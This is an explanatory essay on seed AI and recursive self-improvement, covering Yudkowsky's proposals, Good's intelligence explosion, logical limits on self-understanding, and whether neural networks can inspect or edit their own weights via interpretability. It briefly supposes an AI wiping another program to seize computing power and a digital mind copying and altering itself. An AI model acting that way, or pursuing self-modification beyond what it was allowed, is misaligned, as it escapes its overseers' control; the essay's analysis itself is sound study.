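# Self-understanding of source code as the driver of recursive self-improvement in seed AI proposals

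## What a seed AI is and the argument for it

A seed AI is a proposed artificial intelligence that understands its own design well enough to rewrite it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, coined the term and developed the idea in a series of documents between 1998 and 2002. Human programmers write the first version, the "seed", which starts out less intelligent than they are. It then improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

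Other people had imagined machines that improve machines, but Yudkowsky's proposal stands out because the program improves by understanding its own code. On his account, insufficient understanding is also the main limit on its progress until late in the process.

### Code, compilers and weights

Source code is the text of a program as programmers write and read it, in a language such as C. A computer's processor can run only machine code, a long series of very simple instructions in numerical form, so a program called a compiler translates the source code into machine code. An optimizing compiler also makes the result faster or smaller. For example, if a loop repeats a calculation a thousand times and the answer never changes, the compiler can move the calculation out of the loop so that it happens once.

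An algorithm is the step-by-step method by which a program does a job. Two algorithms can do the same job with very different amounts of computation. To find a name in a directory of a million entries, a program can read from the first page, or it can open the directory in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes about twenty steps. An ordinary optimizing compiler will speed up either method but will not replace the slow one with the fast one, because that would require knowing that the directory is in alphabetical order and that the program's purpose is to find a name.

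A program's architecture is its overall design, meaning what its parts are, what each is for and how they work together. In an artificial mind, the architecture would determine which part forms memories, which part sets goals and what passes between them.

Yudkowsky envisioned programmers designing the parts of a mind and writing them as code. Today's leading AI systems are instead neural networks, which consist of a fairly short program and a huge collection of numbers, often billions of them, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they hold most of what the network can do.

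### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a seed AI descends from an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) observed that a sufficiently good machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly follow. In the famous version he gave six years later, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the notion of a technological singularity to this passage.

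Good's argument does not require the machine to know anything about itself. The machine can design better machines because it outperforms people at everything, and it could design each one from scratch. The argument also starts with a machine already above human level, so it does not explain how to reach that level. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) looked to a better understanding of the human brain or human thought for that, and Good guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Yudkowsky wanted self-improvement to start while a machine was still well below human intelligence and to help it reach human level.

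### The documents, 1998 to 2002

Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* on a mailing list on 7 September 1998 ("transhuman" means more intelligent than humans). In the announcement, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), he said the work was about half finished at 210 kilobytes. One of its alternative titles was *Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences*. He wrote that the philosopher Max More had provoked the work by doubting that human-level AI would immediately lead to superhuman AI.

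About an hour later he posted another message, *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), with long extracts from *Singularity Analysis*, a companion essay that answered More directly. Full copies of *Coding a Transhuman AI* are hard to find today, so readers know the 1998 argument mainly through this essay, which condenses and quotes the longer work. The whole proposal depends on the essay's claim that "understanding program architectures is the main requirement for rewriting your own program" (Yudkowsky, 1998), though he added in brackets that one also needs a compiler. Once a seed AI understood its own architecture, he argued, it could design new abilities for itself and drastically speed up the old ones.

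The definition people quote most readily dates from the following year, when a member of a mailing list dismissed talk of a seed AI turning on humanity. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: AI* that he had invented the term, and defined a seed AI as "an AI that understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and "its own architecture". The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that added intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on. He wrote that this might continue until the AI reached the limits of the available hardware, or until it became intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, and so build whatever it needed next.

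Yudkowsky's correspondent asked what "understand" means for a program, which was a fair question, since much of the argument depends on that verb. In *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered only by pointing to a section of the 1998 work headed "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing".

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned the idea into a plan for reaching "the Singularity", by which he meant the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. The route was a seed AI, "initially dumber than human". The target date was 2010, and preferably 2005, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would otherwise arrive first. Volunteers would build the core of the system in the open. An industry would then grow up around AI tools that helped ordinary programmers find their mistakes, and the seed AI would come out of that industry. He expected the work to need "a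 tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design", not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. He considered Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, the nearest existing thing to a seed AI.

Much of the plan went out of date within a year or so. In May 2000 Yudkowsky released a new version of the technical work, announcing in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he again described a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded that July. In a note added to the plan, Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of seed AI might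 now let a small private team build one without the support of an industry.

*General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001. It too is hard to find in full, but two other texts from that year carry its main ideas. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length treatment of how to give an AI benevolent goals, takes its theory of AI from the lost work and treats a single seed AI that improves itself to superintelligence as the default future. And Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list post, sets out the order of construction in three stages:

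1. The programmers reach for general intelligence. Any self-modification at this stage is unintelligent.
2. The AI begins to apply its general intelligence to its own design, comes to understand that design, and rewrites itself in machine code.
3. Its skills, above all its design skills, rise to human level, or it acquires more computing power, until it passes human intelligence.

Self-understanding plays a role only from stage two. Before that, the AI cannot understand its own code, and human programmers have to supply nearly all the insight.

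The most finished statement is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a long paper written for a volume on general AI. The book version appeared in 2007. Most of the paper concerns how a general intelligence might work at all, and only its third part deals with seed AI, which Yudkowsky now defined as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Unlike the 1999 definition, this one can include a program that does not yet understand its own code, as long as its makers designed it with that understanding in view.

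The 2002 paper also gives a reason from biology for wanting a seed AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without using any intelligence itself, and it is very bad at making changes that help only if they happen together. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so there are words to spare. Evolution cannot simply give a spare word a new meaning, because the change would disrupt proteins all over the organism unless a vast number of matching changes occurred at the same moment. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes when they refactor code, which means reorganising it while keeping its function. Yudkowsky wrote that "Evolution never refactors its code". Designers could refactor a mind throughout its construction, and the half-built mind could help with whatever intelligence it already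 had.

Yudkowsky was firm that an unintelligent program cannot make itself intelligent by self-modification; it must first have general intelligence, at least in a weak form. In *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the work would go into building general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it friendly to humans.

Later usage has blurred the idea somewhat. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, defines a seed AI as one that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. This definition doesn't require the AI to understand its code. A program that changed its code at random and kept whatever worked would qualify, even though it would lack the understanding that Yudkowsky thought would drive the process.

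### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky never numbered the steps of his argument, and they lie scattered over several years of writing. Put in order, there are five.

1. **Access:** a digital mind can read and edit its own design.
2. **Comprehension:** it can come to understand that design, perhaps better than its programmers do.
3. **Feedback:** that understanding yields changes that improve the improver.
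4. **Threshold:** past some point this continues without humans.
5. **Bottleneck:** understanding the architecture is the last major obstacle.

The access premise rests on a contrast with the brain. Yudkowsky observed that people can remember a birthday party but not their hippocampus storing the memory. They can think about their thoughts but cannot think about their individual neurons, let alone rearrange them. A program's code, however, is stored in computer memory, where the program could in principle read and change it.

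Having access to its source code does not mean an AI can understand it, so the argument needs a separate premise about comprehension. In 2002 Yudkowsky gave two reasons to accept one. First, if people can write a human-level AI, then human-level intelligence is enough for the task, and he thought it "the height of biological chauvinism" to suppose that the AI itself could never improve on the code. Second, he argued that the AI could surpass its programmers, not just match them, because humans have no natural feel for code and must write it like an artist painting one pixel at a time. Designers could give an AI a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision, which he called a codic cortex in 1998 and a codic modality in 2002.

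A seed AI's self-improvement can be recursive because the AI is both the engineer and the product, whereas in ordinary engineering the product improves and the engineer stays much the same. If a seed AI finds a better way to search its own memory, it will think slightly better about everything, including its own code, and may spot an improvement it missed the first time. Yudkowsky called this strong self-improvement. Human culture, by contrast, is weakly self-improving, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but the brains doing the work have hardly changed. Yudkowsky conceded that a second round of improvements need not lead to a third.

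Feedback alone may not keep the process going, so the argument also rests on the premise that at some level of ability, each round of changes reveals enough new possibilities to sustain the next without a programmer restarting the process. Yudkowsky called this threshold the Transcend Point in 1998. In 2002 he wrote of open-ended self-improvement and admitted that he had no idea where the threshold lay.

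The bottleneck premise makes this an argument about self-understanding in particular. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck before it understood its own architecture. Until then it could "only optimize optimizers"; afterwards it could write new abilities, new architectures or "outright better AIs". He thought architecture was probably the Transcend Point itself, so an AI that broke through there would go on to Transcend. He allowed that it might still halt later if it lacked the raw computing power for human intelligence. He attached "no great force" to the claim that this was the last bottleneck, and called it "just a guess".

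Someone could accept the claims about access, comprehension, feedback and threshold and still reject that guess because they think some other ingredient is scarcer than understanding. Machines might then improve themselves without limit, but the supply of that ingredient would determine how fast, however well they understood their own source code.

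## What it means for a program to understand its own code

The comprehension premise is only as clear as the word "understand", which Yudkowsky explained in two ways. In 1998 he listed four abilities that build on one another, and in 2002 he graded a mind's model of a thing by how much the mind could do with it.

### Representing, noticing, understanding and inventing

The 1998 explanation was part of Yudkowsky's design for a mind assembled from "domdules", short for domain modules, each of which would handle one kind of subject matter, such as causality, similarity or source code. Yudkowsky wrote in a one-minute summary that a domdule lets an AI represent, notice, understand and invent things in its domain.

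The slow directory program looks for a name by reading from the first page. An AI represents this program if it has data structures that mirror the loop, the comparison, and the list of names. It notices simple facts about these parts, for instance that the loop always starts at the first entry and that the names are in alphabetical order. It understands the program when it connects those facts with goals and recognizes that the loop is there to find a name, and that alphabetical order could help but the program doesn't use it. It can invent if it can start from the goal of finding names quickly and arrive at a program that opens the directory in the middle.

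On this account, understanding code means knowing what it is for. This purpose is hard to infer from the code alone, because a program may contain an instruction to compare two names but not the reason for comparing them. Yudkowsky observed that the coherence of an ordinary program exists only in the programmer's mind, or at best in documentation for human readers. He therefore intended to explain every aspect of a seed AI to the AI itself, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the whole design.

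In July 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that skill at optimizing code would be the sum of many modules, including one for causal analysis and one for combining parts into designs, so he did not expect the code domdule to be enough by itself. On this account, understanding code is largely general intelligence applied to code. Two months later Matt Gingell objected on a mailing list that anyone who had written a program able to understand and improve itself in an open-ended way had "solved the interesting part of the problem already". Yudkowsky answered "Precisely", and called this "the entire problem of seed AI".

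### Grading a model by its uses

Programmers can easily fool themselves about whether a program represents anything. An old-fashioned AI program might contain a symbol named "hamburger" but no knowledge of hamburgers, and it would run exactly the same if the symbol were renamed "G0025". A program can likewise contain a symbol named "my source code" without containing any knowledge of its source code.

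In 2002 Yudkowsky distinguished four grades of "binding" between a model and the thing it models, each a harder test than the last. In a sensory binding, features of the model match features of the thing, though the match may exist mostly in an observer's mind. A predictive binding lets the AI make correct predictions, for example that a search for "Zimmerman" will take nearly a million steps. A decisive binding lets it predict the effects of several actions and choose the best, as when it picks the fastest of three search methods in a library. A manipulative binding lets it describe a result it wants, such as finding any name in under thirty steps, and invent a series of actions that achieves it.

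Rewriting code nearly always requires manipulative understanding, which means reasoning backwards from the desired result. An AI can choose by forecasting the result of every option only when there are few options, and code offers far too many. There are about eight billion strings of seven lowercase letters, and there are more strings of sixty letters, the length of a very short program, than atoms in the observable universe.

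Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with his own typing. He could press any key, but he could not directly make his writing as good as Shakespeare's. He could only improve it by working on things like spelling and needless words, which he changed through keystrokes. A seed AI could likewise change any character of its source code, but it could not set its intelligence directly, because no single character determines it.

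### Four epochs of understanding code

Yudkowsky also divided a seed AI's growing grasp of code into four stages, which he called epochs. He illustrated one of them with the stack, a standard way to store items so that the last one in is the first one out. Programmers commonly build a stack with either an array or a linked list. An array is a row of adjacent slots in memory, and a counter marks the top of the stack. In a linked list, the items can sit anywhere in memory, and each is stored with the address of the item beneath it. The code for the two looks quite different. To add an item, the array version increases the counter and fills a slot, while the linked-list version allocates new memory and copies an address.

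In the first epoch, an AI can change code only in ways that preserve the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does. For example, it might keep the array's counter in a faster part of the processor. It would not recognize that the two pieces of code do the same job, and Yudkowsky did not count this kind of optimization as understanding "in any real sense".

An AI in the second epoch has simple beliefs about what code is for. It knows that both versions of the stack are meant to return the latest item first, so it can swap one for the other, perhaps choosing the linked list because the stack's eventual size is unknown. No AI in 2002 could work this out for itself, but today's language models do so routinely.

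In the third epoch, the AI also examines its own thinking. Suppose a seed AI keeps ideas awaiting its attention in a stack. It measures how quickly useful ideas come up, finds the rate is low, and traces the problem to the stack, which always returns the newest idea rather than the most relevant one. It could then invent and test another arrangement. For this epoch, Yudkowsky requires that the AI be able to connect simple measures of its own mental performance with particular algorithms.

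By the fourth epoch, the AI understands intelligence as the product of the whole system and can trace it through its own thought processes to its source code and stored data. It could ask whether a mind should put ideas in a queue at all, and design a new mental process to replace the queue.

Yudkowsky cautioned about the last two epochs that an AI able to invent algorithms will not necessarily invent good ones, or better ones than its programmers would. Only these two epochs require the AI to know how its code produces its thoughts, a distinction he did not remark on. The first two concern code of any kind, so an AI could be an excellent programmer and still understand very little about itself.

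### Changing code without understanding it

Programs have modified themselves and other programs for decades, mostly without any understanding of the code. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts self-modifying software into three levels. At the lowest level, a program modifies itself without improving. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code with every copy so that antivirus software will not recognise them, but their underlying algorithm stays the same.

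At the middle level, the program improves but is unlikely to become fundamentally more capable. Yampolskiy's examples include genetic programming, which makes random changes to a population of programs, scores each one on a task and breeds from the best. This can produce a very clever program, but the process doesn't involve any understanding of why the program works. Ordinary machine learning is also at this level. A chess program that learns from its games adjusts the numbers it uses to judge positions, but usually not its learning procedure.

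The top level is recursive self-improvement, in which software could repeatedly replace its whole approach. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

An optimizing compiler does not reach the top level, even though programmers can run it on its own source code. Yampolskiy explains that the gains soon run out, because a faster compiler finds the same improvements as before, only sooner. The first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second 3% (his figures are illustrative), and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Yudkowsky similarly expected the self-optimizing compiler in his own plan to produce a superbly optimized design, perhaps with some new tricks, but not a new design with a new purpose.

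Python and some other languages support reflection, which lets a running program list its own functions, inspect the inputs each one takes, and replace a function while it runs. Programmers use reflection every day, for instance in tools that find and run all the tests in a project. Access to its own structure would be useful to a seed AI, but a program can list its functions by name without understanding what any of them is for.

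Yampolskiy defines his three levels by how much a program changes, not by how much it knows. His distinction between two ways of finding improvements is closer to Yudkowsky's concern. A program could search every possible piece of code up to some length and keep one it can prove is better, but this is far too slow in practice. Or it could have enough scientific skill to engineer and test its own replacement. Only the second method requires understanding, and Yampolskiy considers it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

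### Aisa and Aileen

If a seed AI rewrites most of its code, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Yampolskiy suggests avoiding the question by speaking of recursive *source-code* improvement. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to answer it with a hypothetical AI called Aisa.

Aisa solves problems using heuristics, or rules of thumb. If it can detect when it uses a heuristic, and learns which situations trigger it and how well it tends to work, Aisa can predict its own behaviour. If it also learns that giving more computing power to some process yields useful thoughts, and acts on that, it has a manipulative binding to itself. Yudkowsky argued that the statement "Aisa is using heuristic X" then means something when Aisa makes it.

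To think "I am using heuristic X", a program must represent itself as the one using the heuristic. Yudkowsky recalled Douglas Lenat's remark that Cyc, his huge database of common sense, knew that there was a thing called Cyc but did not know that it *was* Cyc. Yudkowsky reasoned that this difference is real only if Aisa models itself differently from how it models a similar AI, which he called Aileen. Aisa can predict that Aileen will use heuristic X, but it can decide whether to use the heuristic itself, and it must take into account that its predictions about itself may change what it does.

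Knowing which code is its own matters a good deal once an AI starts to edit code. Suppose Aisa needs more computing power, finds a machine running some large program, and wipes the program to make room. If that program was Aisa, an accurate model of it would not have helped unless Aisa knew that the model described itself. Or suppose an improvement to Aisa's code takes three changes, and the first two do harm without the third. Aisa should start only if it expects to finish, and by the third change it will be running code altered by the first two.

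A program does not need to be conscious to understand its own code in this sense. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that a seed AI would need self-awareness, but he specified that he meant the ability to model itself, not the capacity for experience.

### Whether a system can understand itself fully

Many people suspect that complete self-understanding is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy collects several arguments for this view. One is that a system would need all its memory to hold a model of itself, leaving none for the results. Any memory it added would become part of the system, so the model would have to include that too, and so on without end.

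The argument applies to a program that tries to keep a complete, uncompressed record of everything in its memory, including the record itself, but not to a program that only needs its own source code. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that, for any job a program can do on a piece of text, there is a program that does that job on its own complete text. This result, his recursion theorem, can be shown with a template that has one blank and contains these instructions: "Take the text in the blank. Put a copy of that text into its own blank, and call the result S. Now do the job on S." The program is this template with its blank filled by a copy of the unfilled template. When it runs, the S that it builds is the exact text of the running program. There is no endless regress because the blank holds only the unfilled template.

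Kleene's recursion theorem shows that no logical obstacle prevents a program from obtaining its own source code, and in practice a program can usually open its own file. But obtaining the code doesn't require understanding it, since a program that only prints its own code satisfies the theorem.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a limit on understanding. No general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Kleene's result gives a quick proof. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts lists. Then there would be a program that obtains its own text, runs the checker on it, and returns every list unchanged if the answer is yes but sorts them if the answer is no. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

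A seed AI, then, could not have an infallible test for whether any proposed rewrite is more intelligent. However, the theorem is about methods that must work on all programs, including ones built to defeat them. Yampolskiy notes that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem. Programmers can tell that a particular sorting routine sorts, and can sometimes prove it. A seed AI also doesn't have to judge every program. It can discard any rewrite it doesn't understand and try another, though it will miss some good ones that way. As Yampolskiy says, it would still have to decide what counts as better, since one version of a program may play better chess and another better poker.

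Other arguments concern Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, a mailing-list thread from October 2004, contains the objection that a seed AI cannot raise its own complexity by rewriting itself, and that for any AI one can construct a problem it will provably answer wrongly. The second point also applies to people if their intelligence is computable, as the poster granted. The first is correct for a system that takes in nothing from outside, as Yudkowsky also observes in *Complexity and Intelligence*. But Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability. If a program that can multiply is given a table of every product up to a million times a million, its complexity barely changes, because a short program can generate the table. Yet the program may answer much faster. A seed AI would also normally read and experiment,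 so it would not be a closed system.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is contradictory. If a program cannot solve a problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. The proof confuses two meanings of "could", being able to do something now and being able to learn to do it. A student who knows no Greek cannot read Homer in Greek today, even if she can learn the language and read him five years from now.

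The hardest of his arguments to dismiss is the one he calls the Munchausen obstacle. A squirrel is not clever enough to understand a squirrel's brain, and perhaps no mind can understand itself. Even a system that understands itself completely at first might lose that ability as it improves, if its complexity grows faster than its intelligence. Humans offer some support for this, since they have had access to their DNA for years and still cannot work out how it produces their intelligence, but nobody wrote DNA to be readable. Engineers routinely improve systems that no one person fully understands by working on one part at a time, and Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to begin with small parts and simple measures of performance. Whether that would be enough later on depends on how far the AI's design can be divided into parts that can be understood separately, which no theorem can establish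 in advance.

### The appeal to Gödel

In *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea*, an April 2026 blog post, Bill Benzon asked how an AI is supposed to work out *what* code to write. He wondered whether believers in recursive self-improvement imagine the AI looking at its own code from outside, as a programmer does, with what he called a "transcendental" perspective. In replies that Benzon included in the post, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 appealed to Gödel, arguing that no system can be "both the object of analysis and the analytical framework simultaneously without remainder". It said that Gödel and Turing could prove things about arithmetic and computation because they stood outside them, but that a system can never reach some truths about itself. On this argument, people would have to keep supplying the outside view.

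Incompleteness does limit what a formal system can prove about itself, which gives the argument real appeal. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms with mechanical rules, if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. But these results concern what a system can prove. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes on *Gödel's Theorem*, quotes the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's summary that no Turing machine can list all the truths of arithmetic, and regards it as a common fallacy to infer from this that machines cannot think. Philosophers still argue about what the theorem implies for minds. The logician Torkel Franzén wrote *Gödel on the net* to correct popular misuses of the theorem, but he left out any criticism of Gödelian arguments in the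 philosophy of mind because he wanted to make only points that experts would accept.

Gödel's method of proof counts against Claude's version. He showed how to encode statements and proofs as numbers, so that arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs. The theorem depends on the system being both the object of analysis and the framework for it. A strong enough system can even prove much of the theorem about itself, namely that *if* it is consistent, there is a certain statement it cannot prove.

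The limit also does not prevent a system from becoming stronger. In a mailing-list message, *About Torkel Franzen's Book*, Marchal (2007) points out that a machine can add the statement of its own consistency to its axioms. This makes it a new machine that is still sound if the old one was, and that can prove many things more briefly. The new machine cannot prove its own consistency either, but it can repeat the step. The machine has to accept each new axiom without proof, which is a serious difficulty for designs that permit a rewrite only after a proof, but not for a program that finds a slow search routine and replaces it.

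A program can view itself from outside in the ordinary sense. It can copy its code to another computer, run the copy on test problems and see what happens, much as a human programmer would. It cannot understand itself "without remainder" if that means knowing every fact about itself, but human programmers also improve programs without knowing every fact about them.

Claude's other argument is that a model's weights are much harder to understand than source code. A programmer who reads source code finds names, logical steps and signs of what the author intended. A language model that inspected its own weights would find hundreds of billions of numbers, and researchers have only begun to work out what such numbers mean. For present-day systems, this is a much better objection than the one based on Gödel, though it depends on the state of research and not on a theorem.

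## Whether a digital mind can read and edit its own design

Yudkowsky compared brains with programs to argue that a digital mind could read and edit its own design. A neural network fits neither category neatly. It runs on a computer that can read and change every part of it, but programmers did not write most of the knowledge it contains.

### Why software should have the advantage

In 2002 Yudkowsky listed several mental processes that people cannot observe in themselves, including how memories form, what directs attention, why one thought follows another and how practice strengthens a skill. People also cannot deliberately change these processes at their source. Yudkowsky thought a software mind might do much better, since a computer can log every step a program takes, and can save the program's entire state and restore it later without loss.

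He attributed the human limitation to the order in which the brain evolved. Most of the brain existed before any animal could reason deliberately, and by his figures modern humans had been around for only 50,000 to 100,000 years. That is long enough to adjust existing tendencies but not to build complicated new machinery, so the brain's older parts never adapted to deliberate inspection, and evolution never reorganised them. He suggested, mostly as a joke, that this might be why people cannot reprogram their own neurons.

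Yudkowsky said that humans can configure ordinary programs completely, but he warned that this might not be true of a real AI, which he said was no more a computer program "than a human is a cell". The important features of a mind are many levels above individual instructions, so a mind that could see every instruction might still not see those features.

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) argued that a digital mind with access to its source code could change how it thinks, but only if it understood its own architecture well enough to know which changes made sense. Designers could make an AI easy to understand, and the AI could even read its own design documents. An upload, meaning a human mind copied into software, might be harder to understand because people might learn to copy brains before they understood them. Sotala also suggested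 that a digital mind with less understanding of itself could make thousands or millions of copies of itself, alter each one differently, test them all for a long time and delete those that got worse or stayed the same.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he argued that the advantages of digital minds include editability and components that could be ten million times faster than neurons. Speed does not help a mind read its own design, but editability would let an experimenter add neurons to one region of a brain in software, or make them more excitable, and see what happened. Like Sotala's copies, editability mainly helps with experiments, and it would do so even if the mind understood nothing about itself.

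### Reading, editing, comprehending and predicting

If an upload of a French teacher had full control of the computer it runs on, it could open the file that records every simulated synapse and change any number in it. It would therefore have permission to read its own design and the ability to edit it. But it would not comprehend the design, because it would have no idea which synapses hold its knowledge of French. If it strengthened ten thousand synapses, it could not predict whether its French would improve or it would have a seizure.

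The 2002 case is strong on reading and editing, but a digital mind would still need its owners' cooperation to do either. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but companies keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers, and a chatbot normally cannot open the file that contains its own weights.

The contrast with brains proves much less about comprehension and prediction, because neither follows from being made of software. Each is also possible without the other. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how it worked, and programmers who understand every line of a program are often surprised by what it does.

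### Six hundred lines and 124 million weights

The strongest objection to the access premise comes from how people build AI today. A short program trains a language model by showing it text, having it predict what comes next, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this an enormous number of times.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its weights are public and it is simple enough to rebuild. In nanoGPT, a teaching version by computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, about 300 lines of code define the network and about 300 more train it. They rely on a much larger library of standard operations, which people also wrote. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, or about 200,000 for each of these 600 lines. The largest has about 1.5 billion, but the same 300 lines define it. Only a few settings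 differ, such as the number of layers, which is 48 instead of 12. Training takes either network from producing gibberish to writing passable English without any change to the code.

Newer models are much larger. OLMo 3 32B, an open model used for the experiments in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), has about 32 billion weights in 64 layers. A person reading one weight per second, without sleep, would need about a thousand years to read them all.

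An AI built on a neural network could read all its source code and learn almost nothing about why it is good at chemistry or bad at chess. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Some proponents of seed AI saw this difficulty early. An old version of the LessWrong entry on seed AI acknowledges that neural networks "may have a much harder time" improving themselves than an AI designed for the purpose.

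The objection concerns the origin of the weights as well as their number. Yudkowsky expected a digital mind to have intelligent designers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) instead compares training with evolution, since both are simple processes that produce very intricate mechanisms. Like the brain, a trained network has no comments explaining its design, and nobody can say what a given weight was meant to do.

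A model in the middle of a conversation also can't directly read its weights, much as a person can't directly read their neurons. The weights process the text, but they aren't part of the model's input. The model would need a tool to open the weights file, and even then the numbers would be far more text than any model can take in at once.

### What would count as its source code

If an AI of this kind is to be a seed AI, something has to play the part of the source code.

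The training code is the obvious candidate, since it is source code in the ordinary sense. Today's language models can explain every line of nanoGPT, so under a literal reading of the 1999 definition, a model with similar code already comes close to understanding its own source code. But training code describes how to produce a mind, and reading it reveals very little about the mind that results. Editing the code doesn't change the existing model either. For the edit to take effect, someone has to train a new model, which takes weeks or months for a leading one.

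The weights are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they determine what the network does. A program can copy, save or change any of them instantly, but it is hard to know which ones to change.

Ordinary software also surrounds the model, including its instructions, its tools and the notes it keeps between tasks. A model can read and change all of this and see the effect within minutes, and some systems already rewrite their own agent software. Such changes can greatly improve a model's performance, but they don't alter the network itself.

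In Yudkowsky's picture, the AI's source code was readable to the AI, contained the mind's actual design, and could be changed with effects that could follow immediately. No single part of a present-day system has all three properties, so it matters which part people mean when they say that an AI can "edit itself".

### Reading a network from outside

If reading a network's weights is not enough to understand it, interpretability research is the field to turn to. Researchers study the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. They cannot simply look up what each unit represents, because most units respond to many unrelated things.

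Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got around this by training a second network to imitate part of the first. Most of its units, which they call features, are inactive at any moment, and the active ones often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For one prompt at a time, the researchers trace which features influenced which others as the model produced the next word, then discard the weaker links. The result is a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. They test it by suppressing or strengthening those features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as they expected.

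Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used 30 million such features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. It also showed a more direct path to the answer. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They understood a small part of the model's reasoning well enough to predict the result of an edit.

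Lindsey and colleagues estimate, though, that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. In tests on a smaller model, the imitation's next word matched the original's about half the time. The method does not explain why the model moves information from one word to another. Even after the researchers discard the weaker links, the diagram for a single word often contains hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

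Such a diagram is also closer to a log of one run of a program than to its source code. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold for every prompt, which would be more like source code. These were often harder to interpret because unrelated features interfere with one another, but the researchers did work out how a model adds small numbers.

An imitation can also get the right answer by a different method from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the same type of imitation network on a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. The imitation replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it. This does little to weaken the Dallas result, because an error of this kind would hide a real middle step, not show a false one, and the swap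 worked in the real model. It is a bigger problem for an AI editing itself, which might remove a part that looks idle in the diagram but is actually in use.

A seed AI would have to do this research on itself. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that automated methods increasingly find the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, but explaining what those parts do still largely requires human analysis. This was true in June 2026, and there is no obvious reason it should stay true.

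### Asking the model

Perhaps a model could observe its own processing directly, without outside tools, as Yudkowsky hoped a seed AI would observe its memory and attention. Asking the model is not enough to show that it can, because models learn from human writing and can talk convincingly about inner experience whether or not they have any access to it.

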